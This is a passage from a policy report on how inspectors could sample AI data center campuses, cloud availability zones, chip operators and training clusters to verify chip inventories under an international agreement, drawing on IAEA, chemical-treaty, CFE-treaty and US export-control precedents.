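The IAEA's Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540) is a 1997 model agreement that expands what states must tell the agency and where its inspectors can go. Article 18 defines a site as the area the state delimits around a nuclear facility, together with any installation in the same place that provides or uses essential services. The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) calls for a separate declaration for each site, with a map and an entry for each building. Each entry gives the building's size and use, and its contents if the use doesn't make them obvious.

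The agency wants all the buildings because a declared facility already has staff, technology, equipment and services that would make it a convenient place to hide undeclared work. This applies at least as well to chips, since running several thousand undeclared chips takes power, cooling and technicians, which an AI campus already has. If inspectors sampled campuses, the place they visited would include a neighboring building described as offices, which would not be on a list of declared AI buildings.

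The IAEA advises states that ownership should not decide whether a building belongs to a site. Its guidelines include an example from an imaginary country, Ruritania, whose nuclear research center has 22 buildings. One building remains part of the site even though another organization leases about a third of it. Three other buildings, which once housed research on uranium ore, are no longer part of the site because the research ended and private companies bought the buildings for bioengineering and solid-state physics. Ruritania explains the change in an attachment, and the new owners say they are willing to meet the agency.

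Those three buildings no longer house nuclear work, so the example would not justify leaving out a building that was still full of AI chips after a sale. The American guidance on chemical sites, however, would probably remove the building from the seller's plant site, regardless of its contents, if an independent company bought and ran it. Either approach could work for a sampling frame, as long as a building that leaves one entry appears in another. Inspectors could miss the building if the seller removed it from its declaration and the buyer never filed one.

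Under both treaties, the inspected party draws the first version of the boundary. The IAEA can ask for an explanation when a boundary looks odd, such as when someone appears to have redrawn it to exclude a building.

### Epoch AI's database as a trial sampling frame

Epoch AI's database comes closest to a public list of AI campuses. It has one record for each site or campus, and its late November 2026 version had 96. The 2025 launch version had 13, all in the United States, with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that companies had received worldwide. Epoch AI estimated that the database covered about 15 percent of the total at launch and 45 percent in November 2026. Some of the increase came from campuses already in the database, such as Abilene, which went from one working building to eight.

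A list of 96 campuses is short enough for a small inspectorate to use. Ten visits a year would give each campus slightly more than a one-in-ten chance of being inspected. The Epoch AI database also has 576 dated progress records, an average of six per campus. Each includes an IT power figure, which inspectors could use to give large campuses a higher chance of selection. Some of the evidence is indirect. For example, according to a record for March 2026, fewer cars were parked beside newly finished buildings at Abilene than beside the first two, which suggested the new ones might still be starting up.

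The main weakness is that the database is incomplete. If inspectors drew only from its records, more than half of the world's AI computing capacity would probably have no chance of a visit. Epoch's estimate is uncertain, so the missing share could be anywhere from 22 to 70 percent.

The gaps also vary by country, because Epoch AI applies a lower size threshold outside the United States to make its coverage more balanced globally. A medium-sized American campus could therefore be missing while a similar one elsewhere is included. Epoch AI also leaves out most older sites and possibly many under 100 MW. By Scher and Thiergart's estimate of 6 MW for 5,000 H100s, a site just below 100 MW could hold around 80,000 of them.

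Epoch built the database to inform the public, so these are limits on using it for a different purpose. It would be an inadequate sampling frame for a real inspection scheme but more useful as a check on declarations, since any campus that Epoch can find but a state has not declared needs an explanation.

### Three companies in one business park

The New Albany Business Park in Ohio shows that a list of campuses depends on how a campus is defined. While researching Meta's Prometheus data center there, Epoch AI's analysts also found sites belonging to Amazon Web Services and Microsoft. Their satellite image outlines each company's sites in a different color.

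Under the American reading of the chemical treaty, New Albany would have at least three entries, because three companies run their own operations there. The IAEA definition is less clear. Ownership is not supposed to matter, so a state might draw one boundary around the whole park if the sites shared essential services. It might also treat the three companies' facilities as separate neighboring sites.

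Separate entries seem better for inspecting chips. Meta cannot let inspectors into Microsoft's buildings and has no reason to hold the serial numbers of Microsoft's chips. If the whole park were one unit, one visit would require access and inventories from three competitors, and the count would be incomplete if any of them refused.

The drawback of separate entries is that transfers between companies change the totals again. If Amazon took over 720 of Meta's chips and moved them next door, Meta's total would fall and Amazon's would rise, while the total for the park stayed the same. But such a transfer would be a deal between two companies, which should leave records that inspectors can compare, whereas moving racks between two buildings of the same company might leave only an internal note.

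Prometheus raises the opposite problem, because a single name covers more than one place. Epoch AI describes the New Albany location as one of the data center's sites, but the 2025 launch post lists Prometheus as one item among the data centers likely to reach 1,000 MW. If a sampling frame did the same and inspectors went only to New Albany, they would miss the chips at the other locations and underestimate the total. The American guidance on chemical sites avoids this by requiring a plant site to be contiguous. The IAEA would accept a site made up of two or more separate areas, which is harder to use when each unit is meant to be a place to send a team.

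These cases suggest a working rule that defines a campus as one continuous piece of land on which one company runs the computing equipment. Its entry would include every building there, whatever the declared use. No treaty uses this exact rule, which combines the contiguity and single operator of the chemical treaty with the building-by-building list of the Additional Protocol.

Some campus boundaries would still be uncertain. When Epoch AI measured its three campuses, it traced what it could see rather than exact property lines. It included the substations next to xAI's Colossus building in Memphis, even though the substations might be on separate property, but it would have left out a power plant farther away. This uncertainty often doesn't matter to inspectors counting chips, because substations have no racks. The eight main buildings at Abilene cover about 0.36 square kilometers of a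 3.5-square-kilometer site, so a dispute over the outer boundary would usually concern land with nothing to count. It would matter much more if the disputed land had a warehouse on it.

### Very unequal campuses

Campuses differ enormously in size. The Colossus site covers 0.39 square kilometers, while Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana covers 11 square kilometers, 28 times as much. But land area is a poor guide to the number of chips. In late 2025, Epoch AI expected Hyperion's first phase to open in January 2028, so one of the largest sites in the country would have no working AI buildings for another two years.

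Computing capacity varies at least as much. Google's three working buildings in Omaha have about 199,000 H100-equivalents, compared with just over a million at Abilene. In its launch post, Epoch estimated that Hyperion and Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin would have about five million each when complete. Each would have about a thousand times the capacity of the 5,000-chip site that Scher and Thiergart think a country could hide.

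If every campus has the same chance of a visit, differences like these can make an estimate badly wrong. Suppose a company has one campus with 400,000 chips and nine with 20,000 each, for a total of 580,000. Inspectors pick two of the ten at random and multiply their count by five. If they miss the large campus, which happens 80 percent of the time, they estimate 200,000 chips. If they pick it, they estimate 2.1 million. The estimates average out to the correct total over many draws, but each one is far from it.

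The usual remedy is to visit the largest places every time and sample only the rest. In this example, inspectors would count the 400,000 chips at the large campus, visit one of the other nine and multiply its 20,000 by nine, for a total of exactly 580,000. Real campuses would vary more, but the error would still be far smaller. EIA used a milder version when it sampled large buildings at a higher rate. However, the largest campuses then take up a fixed share of each year's visits, and their operators know that inspectors are coming, though they need not know when.

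### Too much for one visit

A large campus may also be more than one team can handle. According to SECO and Spiez Laboratory's *Training on CWC Obligations for Industry*, a Swiss presentation for chemical companies, the OPCW sends two to six inspectors to an industrial site. The full check of Abilene would take six people eight ten-hour days, but two people would need more than 23.

A count that long weakens the main argument for sampling campuses, which is that transfers between buildings leave the total unchanged. This is true only if inspectors count all the buildings at about the same time. If they finish the first building on Monday and reach the eighth a week later, staff could move racks from the first to the eighth in between, and inspectors would count the same chips twice. They could find the duplicates by comparing serial numbers, unless someone had changed the labels. If they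 couldn't rely on serial numbers, they would have to seal each building after counting it, which would interfere with repairs.

Inspectors don't have to count the whole campus, though. They can draw campuses first and then draw a few buildings within each. If they choose the probabilities well, this also removes most of the problem of unequal sizes. Suppose the list has *M* buildings in total and campus *i* has *Mᵢ* of them. Inspectors draw *n* campuses, giving each a chance proportional to its number of buildings, and then draw *m* buildings at random on each campus. The chance that they visit any particular building is

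*(n × Mᵢ / M) × (m / Mᵢ) = n × m / M*

If campuses are drawn with probability proportional to their number of buildings, and inspectors visit the same number of buildings on each, a building's overall chance of selection doesn't depend on the size of its campus. Suppose the list has 200 buildings, and inspectors draw ten campuses and visit two buildings on each. Abilene, with eight buildings, would have a 40 percent chance of selection, and each of its buildings would then have a 25 percent chance, or 10 percent overall. Omaha, with three working buildings, would have a 15 percent chance, and each of its buildings would then have a two-in-three chance, which also comes to 10 percent. Campuses with only one building would need separate treatment, because inspectors can't visit two buildings there.

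Each visit would now take a team of six about two days. But a count of the whole campus stays the same when chips move between its buildings, and inspectors who see only two of Abilene's eight buildings lose that advantage. Chips moved into or out of those two would affect the result, as they would if the building were the primary sampling unit.

The Additional Protocol's format offers a way around this. The operator would keep one declaration for the campus, with a separate list of serial numbers for each building, and would update it whenever racks moved. Inspectors would copy the lists on arrival and only then select buildings at random. The lists would already reflect routine moves. If staff learned which buildings were next and rushed in racks from elsewhere to fill a gap, those racks' serial numbers would be on the wrong building's list. To hide the move, the operator would also have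 to swap labels, as the indictment in the Super Micro case alleges, and inspectors would need to test chips electronically to detect the swap.

This arrangement makes the result at each campus less certain. If all the missing chips at Abilene came from one building, a team that inspected two of the eight buildings at random would have a three-in-four chance of overlooking the shortfall. A full count would find it, but would take the same team four times as long.

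## Sampling cloud regions and availability zones

Cloud providers already publish lists of their regions and availability zones, because customers use them to choose where their software runs. Inspectors who sampled campuses would have to compile their own list and settle a boundary for each campus. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, lists 109 zones in 34 regions. Its list has about as many zones as Epoch AI's has campuses (96), though it covers only one company.

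Providers also manage their equipment by zone. AWS, for example, may close a zone to new customers when it has trouble expanding it. So if inspectors asked for everything in one zone, the provider's staff would know what they meant, which is less certain for a "campus". Google Cloud publishes the types of machine that customers can rent in each zone. In Ashburn, Virginia, the zone us-east4-b offers GPU machines called A4 and A4X, while us-east4-a offers neither. None of the three zones in Bangkok offers GPUs. Inspectors could use this information to give zones with more AI hardware a higher chance of a visit, although a zone with no GPUs for rent might still contain chips that Google keeps for itself.

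The list also changes slowly. Alestic's *Matching EC2 Availability Zones Across AWS Accounts* (2009), an independent guide for AWS users, counted just over 30 zones in 11 regions in its 2014 update. The list has since grown by about seven zones a year. It doesn't change when AWS adds a building to an existing zone.

### What the providers mean by a zone

A zone exists to limit the damage from a failure. If a company runs copies of its website in two zones, a power cut in one should not take the site down.

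Microsoft's *What are availability zones?* defines a zone in its Azure cloud as a logical grouping of one or more physically separate data centers within a region. Each zone has its own power, cooling and network. Zones in the same region are typically several kilometers apart and usually within 100 kilometers of each other. Microsoft assigns each data center to a physical zone, so a list of Azure's physical zones should not include the same building twice. But some Azure regions have no zones, and a sampling frame of zones would miss them unless each had its own entry.

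Google Cloud's *Geography and regions* calls regions and zones "logical abstractions of underlying physical resources". Google tries to keep a failure of power, cooling or networking from affecting two zones at once. A region normally has at least three zones in at least three data centers, but in Stockholm, Mexico, Osaka and Montreal the three zones occupy only one or two data centers, so at least two zones in each of those regions must share one. In a sample of zones, a shared data center would have more than one chance of selection, like a campus listed twice. Inspectors could correct for this only if Google told them which zones were in which data center. Google is expanding all four regions to at least three data centers, which should reduce the overlap.

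Google's general description of zones gives no minimum distance between them. Google Cloud's *VMware Engine stretched private clouds* requires two zones more than 10 kilometers apart for one product, which suggests that not every pair is that far apart.

AWS has at least three zones in every region. Its list gives a state or country for each zone, but not the number of data centers in it or the distance to the next zone. Alestic described a zone as roughly one data center, defined so that no single failure should affect two zones. That description is too old to show how many data centers a zone has today.

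These definitions group machines that might fail together, whereas inspectors need to know which machines they can reach through the same entrance. Neither Microsoft nor Google says the data centers in one zone must be next to each other. Two buildings on opposite sides of a city could be in the same zone, although they would be two campuses under the contiguity rule for chemical plant sites.

### From a zone's name to a building

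An AWS customer chooses a zone by a name such as us-east-1a, in which us-east-1 is the region and the final letter is the zone. For accounts opened before November 2025, AWS assigns the letters separately for each account in its oldest regions, so one customer's us-east-1a can be in a different place from another's. AWS's *S3 Express One Zone Availability Zones and Regions* explains that separate assignment spreads out customers, who would otherwise tend to crowd into the first zone.

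Each zone also has a fixed ID, such as use1-az1, which refers to the same physical location for every customer. Accounts opened since November 2025 all use the same letters for the zones, and in December 2025 AWS began letting customers use the fixed ID when they create a machine, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 now supports Availability Zone ID across several EC2 APIs* (2025).

Suppose three companies with older accounts rent AI chips from AWS and declare them by zone name:

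| Customer | Declared zone | Fixed zone ID | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | us-east-1a | use1-az4 | 2,000 |
| B | us-east-1a | use1-az2 | 2,000 |
| C | us-east-1c | use1-az4 | 500 |

If inspectors sorted these declarations by zone name, they would expect 4,000 chips in us-east-1a. If they then used A's account to locate that zone, they would go to use1-az4 and find 2,500 chips, of which 500 belonged to C. It would seem that 1,500 chips were missing, even though all three customers had told the truth.

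To trace each customer's zone name to physical hardware, inspectors would first need the zone's fixed ID, which the customer can look up with a standard AWS command. They would then need the address of every data center with that ID, and the racks and serial numbers assigned to the customer, all of which only AWS could provide.

Microsoft Azure similarly shows customers numbered logical zones, which Microsoft matches to physical zones when a customer opens a subscription. Oracle, which offers a database service on Azure, gives an example in which "AZ 1" in the East US region is the physical zone eastus-az1 for one subscription and eastus-az3 for another. Customers can look up the match for their own subscription, and Microsoft has a tool for comparing matches across several subscriptions. Inspectors would still have to ask Microsoft which data centers belong to eastus-az1.

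Google may have an additional layer between a zone and its hardware. Server24's *Regions & Zones* describes a cloud platform that hosts each zone in one or more clusters (groups of physical machines) and matches zones to clusters separately for each customer organization. The text appears to be an older Google page with the brand name changed, so it is weak evidence about Google's current system. Google Cloud's current description of regions and zones doesn't mention such a layer, and inspectors would have to ask Google whether it still exists. If it does, two organizations with machines in us-central1-a could be using different clusters, and inspectors could not tell from the zone name.

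Even a customer who knows the right zone may not know which physical machine they are using. During maintenance, Google can move a running virtual machine to different hardware in the same zone without the customer doing anything. Some types of virtual machine have to stop and restart instead.

Most of this trouble would disappear if providers alone filed declarations, because they could use their own fixed identifiers. But under the scheme Baker and colleagues describe, users would file too, and inspectors would have to convert every customer's zone names into physical locations before they could compare the two sets of declarations.

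### AI data centers outside the public zones

Inspectors can test the public lists against known data centers. AWS says that the geography it gives for a zone is where the zone's infrastructure is physically located. Its zones in the United States are in Virginia, Ohio, California and Oregon, with another due in Maryland. But Epoch AI has identified Amazon data centers in Mississippi and Indiana, neither of which is on the list. Unless AWS counts those sites as part of a zone listed under another state, inspectors who sampled only from its zones would never visit them.

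Google's campus in Omaha, Nebraska, is harder to assign to a zone. Google lists no standard zones in Omaha, and the nearest ones it lists are across the Missouri River in Council Bluffs, Iowa. The Omaha buildings might belong to one of those zones, or Google might use them only for its own work. Meta's Hyperion and xAI's Colossus are easier to classify because they are not part of AWS, Azure or Google Cloud. A sampling frame made from those three providers' zones would leave them out.

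Google does have separate zones for AI, and they would be the obvious ones to inspect. Google Cloud's *AI Zones* describes them as having large numbers of GPUs and TPUs for training and running models, at a distance from the region's standard zones. It lists two:

| AI zone | Location | Parent zone | Location of the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| us-central1-ai1a | Lincoln, Nebraska | us-central1-a | Council Bluffs, Iowa |
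| us-south1-ai1b | Austin, Texas | us-south1-b | Dallas, Texas |

An AI zone's parent is a standard zone that has the same software update schedule and sometimes shares infrastructure with it. If inspectors drew us-central1-a and went to Council Bluffs, they would miss the AI zone's chips in Lincoln. Their sampling list would need a separate entry and address for each AI zone. Google Cloud's *TPU regions and zones* says only that AI zones are typically within a five-millisecond radius of standard zones. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so even if the five milliseconds cover a round trip, an AI zone could be about 500 kilometers of cable away from a standard zone.

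An ordinary customer account may not show AI zones. An administrator has to enable them for a project, and if their visibility is off, Google leaves them out of its online console and zone listings, according to Google Cloud's *Manage AI zone visibility*. Google's explanation of zone names uses us-west4-ai2b as an example, but its table of AI zones does not list it. The name may be only an illustration, but inspectors would have to ask Google whether the zone exists.

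AWS also shows different zones to different accounts. Newer accounts can use only two of the three zones in Northern California, and AWS says that if it can no longer expand a zone, it may eventually remove that zone from the list for new accounts, though the chips would still be there. The 2014 list on Alestic included us-gov-west-1, a region for US government customers, but AWS's current table doesn't include it.

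Smaller sites can fall outside the list too. AWS's Local Zones and Wavelength sites, which put computing closer to users, are separate from its 109 availability zones. Google leases some of its data centers, so a public zone can include space in a building owned by another company. Google also sells a system called GDC air-gapped that can run without a connection to Google Cloud or the internet. Google Cloud's *Zones in GDC air-gapped* describes a "zone" as including racks of equipment, some of it GPUs, in the customer's own data center. These zones share a name with Google's public ones, but inspectors would need the customer's permission to enter them.

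### Amazon's reported 900 facilities

Press reports in late 2025 said Amazon was using more than 900 facilities. AWS's zone list doesn't count buildings, so the number can't be checked against it and should be treated as unverified.

If all 900 facilities belonged to the 109 zones, a zone would have more than eight on average. Inspectors who drew one zone might then have to visit eight or more addresses, possibly spread across a metropolitan area, or sample a few of them at a second stage. If many facilities were outside the zones, the average would be lower, but the zone list would miss more of Amazon's sites. Some combination of these two problems is likely, and both would remain if the true number of facilities were half as large.

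The number of facilities is also a poor measure of the number of AI chips. A rented room with a few racks of network equipment and a building full of Trainium chips could each count as one facility. To decide how often to visit a zone, inspectors would need to know how many chips are in each of its buildings.

### Whether inspectors can draw a zone without addresses

Inspectors could draw ten of AWS's 109 zone IDs at random today. If they drew use1-az4, they would learn only that the zone is in Virginia. They would need Amazon to tell them where in Virginia the zone's data centers are, and they would have no fence or property line to check its answer against.

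If Amazon supplied the addresses of a zone's buildings only after the draw, it could hide a building with missing chips by leaving it out or claiming it belonged to another zone, without moving any racks. Providers would therefore have to file a complete list of addresses before the draw, with the zone and chip count for each building, and inspectors would have to search for buildings missing from the list.

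Such a list seems feasible. Google Cloud says its certificate for ISO/IEC 27001, an international information security standard, lists all its cloud data center locations. This suggests that Google has already given addresses to an outside body. But that list covers Google's cloud business, so inspectors would need a separate declaration for any data centers that Google uses only for itself.

Once inspectors have the addresses, though, they can sample buildings or campuses directly instead of sampling zones, and can include those that belong to no zone. Sampling regions first could still reduce travel, because a team could visit several buildings on one trip. Counties would work just as well for this. No provider could change their boundaries, and they would include sites run by companies such as Meta and xAI.

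The zone ID is therefore most useful as a column in the list of buildings. Inspectors could use it to match a customer's declaration to the provider's, and to check that the buildings in a zone together account for the chips that customers say they rent there. But inspectors can't use zones as the primary sampling unit without a declared list of addresses, and once they have that list, sampling zones has little advantage over sampling the buildings on it.

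## Sampling operators

Inspectors could list every company that runs AI chips and draw companies instead of cloud zones. If they drew Oracle, the unit would cover every site where Oracle runs AI chips, including all eight buildings at Abilene.

### Why a company's books can close

A company can sign a declaration and pay a fine. It also has reason to track its chips, since it has to pay suppliers, insure the equipment and write down its value each year. Suppliers keep copies of the invoices, so inspectors can compare two sets of records.

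The accounting formula that nuclear inspectors use for a single area also works for a whole company. If a company trucks 3,000 chips from Ohio to Texas, its total chip count stays the same. Inspectors who kept separate accounts for each campus would have to record and check both a shipment in Ohio and a receipt in Texas.

The best argument for sampling operators is that it lets inspectors follow chips between an operator's sites. Suppose inspectors find 3,000 chips missing from an operator's Ohio campus, and the operator shows them a note saying the chips were transferred to Texas. If the inspectors sampled only the Ohio campus, they must either accept the note or make an unplanned trip. If they sampled the operator, the Texas site is already part of the unit they are checking.

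But inspectors can only establish the company's physical stock by counting it at every site. A team of six would need 80 ten-hour days to count ten campuses the size of Abilene, and the company could move chips during that time. Ten such teams could finish in eight days, but that would take 60 inspectors. In practice, inspectors would probably visit some of the sites and estimate the stock at the rest. They could still reconcile purchases, disposals and site inventories on paper for the whole company, and use the visits to test whether the inventories are accurate. Financial auditors do something similar when they reconcile a ledger and check a sample of its items.

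### Oversight through cloud providers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) argues that companies supplying computing power are well placed to help regulate AI. Many AI developers rent their chips, so a regulator that works through the provider doesn't have to find every developer separately. The provider already knows who its customers are and how much computing time each one buys.

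Heim and colleagues would have providers secure the hardware and the AI systems on it, keep records for governments, verify what customers are doing, and act against customers who break the rules. Providers need not read customers' data to verify what they are doing, because information that providers largely have already can indicate whether a job is large-scale training or everyday use of a finished model, and how much computing it has used.

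Their proposal concerns oversight of a provider's customers, so using it to justify sampling operators is an inference. A company that can report on thousands of customers can presumably also report where its own chips are, but it has less reason to be candid about itself. Google, for example, rents chips to others and also trains its own models, and no independent provider can report on that training to inspectors. A scheme that relies on cloud providers also misses companies that buy chips for their own use and put them in a colocation building, unless it lists those companies as operators.

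### Military units that shared a site

Arms-control inspectors have selected organizations for inspection before. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe limited the tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons of NATO and Warsaw Pact countries. Like chips, these weapons belong to an organization that can move them. Under the treaty's *Protocol on Inspection*, an "object of verification" could be a military formation or unit, such as a brigade, a regiment, an air wing or an independent battalion. Countries told each other how many weapons each unit held and where, and inspectors compared those figures with what they found. Storage depots and some other facilities also counted as objects of verification.

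The treaty used a different term, "declared site", for the place that contained the objects. If a site held several objects, inspectors had to choose which one to inspect. They could then go anywhere on the site except areas that belonged exclusively to another object.

If two cloud companies share a building and inspectors sample the first company, the same rule would let them enter its halls and any common storeroom, but not the second company's locked halls. This protects the second company's commercial secrets, but it also means the first company could hide undeclared chips in those halls if the second agreed to help. Inspectors who sampled the whole building could check those halls too.

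A site shared by two or more operators also has more than one chance of being visited, like a campus listed twice. Under the treaty, the number of inspections a country had to accept depended on its objects of verification rather than its sites, so two brigades at one base counted twice.

When weapons belonged to troops stationed in another country, the *Protocol on Inspection* called for an escort team with people from both the host country and the troops' own country, unless the two agreed otherwise. Data center inspections could use a similar arrangement, in which the landlord would give inspectors access to the site and the chip owner would provide the inventory.

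The treaty also allowed challenge inspections in "specified areas" away from the declared sites, where inspectors could look for weapons that no unit had reported. Inspectors sampling from a list of companies would need a similar power, since a company with chips at a secret site would leave that site out of its declaration.

### How US export rules moved from places to companies

American export rules have used both data centers and companies as the unit of approval. The rules govern who may receive chips, not whom to inspect, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had to settle many of the same questions about boundaries.

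In October 2024, BIS created the Data Center Validated End-User authorization, which let approved companies receive chips without a separate license for each shipment. The rule in the Federal Register (2024) tied each approval to "specific data centers". Within a country, a company could move the chips only to another of its own approved locations. It had to report twice a year on its inventory, its customers and how they used the computing power, and to allow on-site reviews.

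BIS kept the public list of approved companies from an older version of the program, and it shows that an approval can be held by a company but cover only specific premises. The entry for the chip designer AMD's Chinese business names four numbered buildings and one unit of a fifth in a Shanghai technology park, as well as premises in Beijing.

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* split the data center authorization in two. Companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied and partner countries and territories could apply for a Universal authorization, a single approval that would cover their data centers everywhere except Macau and arms-embargoed countries such as China. Companies headquartered elsewhere, other than in those excluded places, could apply for a National authorization, which Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's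 *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes as permission to build in specified locations.

BIS set the National limits in total processing performance (TPP), its measure of a chip's computing power. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limits in the table equal roughly 40,000 H100s at the start of 2025 and 320,000 in 2027.

| Authorization | Scope | Limit on computing power |
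|---|---|---|
| 2024 Data Center | Specific data centers of one company | Conditions set for each approval |
| 2025 Universal | One company's data centers across many countries | Shares of the company's worldwide total |
| 2025 National | One company's data centers in one country | 633 million TPP in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 |

A Universal company could place no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the 19 favored countries and territories, and no more than 7 percent in any single country outside them. If the company was American, it also had to keep at least half of that computing power in the United States.

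Inspectors could not check these percentages by visiting one campus. Suppose an American company declares the equivalent of a million H100s worldwide and has 68,000 in a country where the 7 percent limit applies. It appears to comply, because it is allowed 70,000 there. But if its true worldwide total is only 900,000, the limit falls to 63,000 and the company exceeds it. Inspectors could count every chip in that country correctly and still wrongly conclude that the company complies. An agreement that limits the share of a company's chips in one country therefore needs a company-wide figure, whichever unit inspectors sample.

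Even so, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted information by facility. *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, which contains the conditions for approved companies, called for "a complete facility-specific chip accounting" every February and August. It covered the company's parents and subsidiaries too, so chips moved to a sister company would still be counted. Companies also had to account for chips they had lost, damaged, relocated or resold.

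A Universal company had to notify BIS 180 days before chips went to a new data center and 60 days before it moved chips between countries. But it could choose to have the public list show a corporate address for the new location instead of the physical one. BIS would have known where to send inspectors, but an outsider relying on the list might have sent them to a head office.

The penalties applied to the whole company. If it broke the conditions, BIS could revoke its status in one country or worldwide and deny it chip allocations or export licenses. A company tempted to hide chips at one site would have to consider the risk to its supply everywhere else, a loss much harder to absorb than a penalty on the offending building alone.

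The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the January framework, and its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says the framework was never enforced. The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It also removed the Data Center Validated End-User authorization, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a guide to the changes by the law firm Holland & Knight.

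The replacement is based on who receives the computing power. A supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center if it knows the center will give companies from China and certain other countries remote access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, from one site or several linked ones. As Holland & Knight explain, the supplier has to obtain information about how the data center checks its customers. If the data center can't or won't provide enough, BIS presumes that the supplier knew. This uses the provider's knowledge of its customers much as Heim and colleagues suggest, but it gives inspectors no information about whether the provider's inventory is accurate.

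### Who counts as the operator

In its 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acknowledged that one data center could involve several companies. It distinguished the parties that own the data center, guard it, own the AI hardware, provide its digital security and can use it. These five roles could belong to one company or to five.

BIS made the hardware owner responsible for applying. If the owner could not vouch for everything in the application, it had to name the other companies involved, and BIS could ask them for written assurances. If a different company operated the hardware, that company needed its own authorization.

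At Abilene, a list of operators could count the same million H100-equivalents three times. Crusoe, Oracle's landlord there, is also a specialist cloud company that sells computing time on AI chips. If the form asked which data centers it operates, it could reasonably include the campus, although the chips are Oracle's. Which company lists Abilene depends on the question:

| Question on the form | Company that would list Abilene |
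|---|---|
| Whose buildings are they? | Crusoe |
| Who owns and runs the chips? | Oracle |
| Who uses them? | OpenAI |

The choice of question also changes which companies look large. In a list by chip owner, OpenAI's entry would not include Abilene, although OpenAI uses the whole campus. In a list by user, OpenAI would be one of the biggest entries and Oracle's would shrink. In a list by building owner, a landlord with no chips could be near the top.

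For counting chips, the hardware owner is the best choice, because its name is on the invoice and it should have the serial numbers. This fails when a bank or leasing company holds title and has never seen the equipment. In that case, an agreement could assign the chips to the company that runs them and require the title holder to confirm the number. If the agreement limits training, inspectors would also need to know who uses the chips, but they could record the user in a second column without listing the same chips twice.

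However "operator" is defined, companies merge, split and create subsidiaries more easily than they move buildings. A company could put 5,000 chips in a new subsidiary and keep the subsidiary off its declaration. The 2025 reporting rule dealt with this by treating parents and subsidiaries together. Joint ventures are harder because if two companies each own half of a campus, both have a claim to list it, and someone has to decide which of them will.

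### A draw from so few companies

A small number of companies appear to own most of the world's AI computing capacity. Companies don't publish full inventories, so inspectors would need declarations to learn the exact shares, but the size of individual projects gives some idea. By Epoch AI's estimates, Meta's Hyperion and Microsoft's Fairwater, when complete, will each have about a third as much capacity as companies worldwide had received by late 2025. Their shares of the world total will be smaller than that, because the total will have grown by then.

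With so few large companies, random selection hardly matters. Inspectors would normally select each company with probability proportional to its size. If they draw *n* companies, one with a share *s* of all chips would have a probability of *n × s*. Once that reaches one, inspectors have to include the company every time.

Suppose 25 companies own all the chips. Five of them have 30, 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent, and the other 20 have 1 percent each. Inspectors can draw eight. For the largest company, *n × s* is 2.4, so it is certain to be included, and so are the next two. That leaves five places for companies that together own 35 percent. The company with 10 percent now has a figure above one as well, so it takes another place. The remaining four places go to companies with 25 percent between them:

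| Company's share | Number of companies | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 30 percent | 4 | Certain |
| 5 percent | 1 | 80 percent |
| 1 percent | 20 | 16 percent each |

Inspectors would visit the owners of 75 percent of the chips every year, without random selection. The first stage would be a census of these big companies plus a small random sample of the others.

Inspectors could give all 25 companies the same chance of being selected, but in a year when they missed the two largest, they would have no direct evidence about half of the world's chips. They also couldn't assume that those two behave like the rest. Whether a company hides chips probably depends on decisions at its head office, so an accurate inventory at one company is weak evidence about another. Buildings run by the same company are more likely to resemble each other.

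### Covering every large company and sampling its sites

Inspectors could include every large company instead of selecting some at random. Each company would file company-wide accounts, and inspectors would sample its buildings or campuses. Survey statisticians would call each company a stratum, meaning a group that is always included and sampled separately. The primary sampling unit would then be the building or campus, because that is the first thing inspectors select at random.

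Suppose three companies have 20, 12 and 8 sites of similar size, and inspectors can afford ten visits. They could make five, three and two visits respectively, chosen at random, so that every site has a one-in-four chance. For company *k*, with *Nₖ* sites of which inspectors visit *nₖ*, the estimated stock is

*(Nₖ / nₖ) × (chips counted at the nₖ sites)*

Here, inspectors would multiply each company's count by four and add the three results. The estimate would still depend on which sites they drew, but no longer on which companies. If they had drawn one company and counted all its sites, they would have needed between eight and 20 visits and learned nothing about the other two companies.

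This plan keeps most of the advantages of using the company as the unit. The company still signs one declaration and faces one set of penalties, and inspectors can still compare its total with its suppliers' sales. If the company says that chips missing in Ohio went to Texas, inspectors can check whether the Texas inventory already lists their serial numbers. To do this, they must have copied every site's inventory before drawing the sample, as they would for the buildings on a campus.

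Under this plan, inspectors don't do a full physical count. If they visit five of a company's 20 sites, they can't be sure the other 15 inventories are accurate, and they won't detect a site full of dummy servers from company-wide paperwork. For a company already under suspicion, it may be worth sending several teams to do a physical count at every site at the same time.

A company can also have data centers in countries that haven't joined the agreement, where inspectors may have no right to enter. The company could then claim that any missing chips had been moved to one of those countries. An agreement could make companies answerable for chips at all their sites as a condition of buying more, as the 2025 American rules would have done, but someone would still have to get in to see the chips. Until then, inspectors could verify counts only at the sites they can reach, and would have to list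 the others separately as unverified.

Small companies need different treatment because there may be too many to cover in full. EIA identified 196 data center companies in just three American regions for its 2026 pilots, though many of them probably have few or no AI chips. Inspectors could choose a random sample of these companies and check all their sites. Most would have only one or two sites, so a full physical count would be practical. Small operators could therefore serve as primary sampling units without the problems that arise with Amazon or Google.

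## Sampling logical training clusters

A logical cluster is a set of chips networked to work on one training job, whether they are in one hall or two cities. Even with a complete list of companies and their sites, inspectors wouldn't know which chips can work together. If an agreement limits the training of large AI models, this information may matter most.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes banning training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations (single steps of arithmetic) and requiring approval for those of more than 10²². An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training job might use 40 percent of that. At this rate, 1,000 H100s would reach the 10²⁴ limit in about 29 days, and 100 would take about 290. The total matters because ten sites with 100 chips each, if they can work together efficiently, could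 reach the limit in about a month, while one of them alone would need most of a year.

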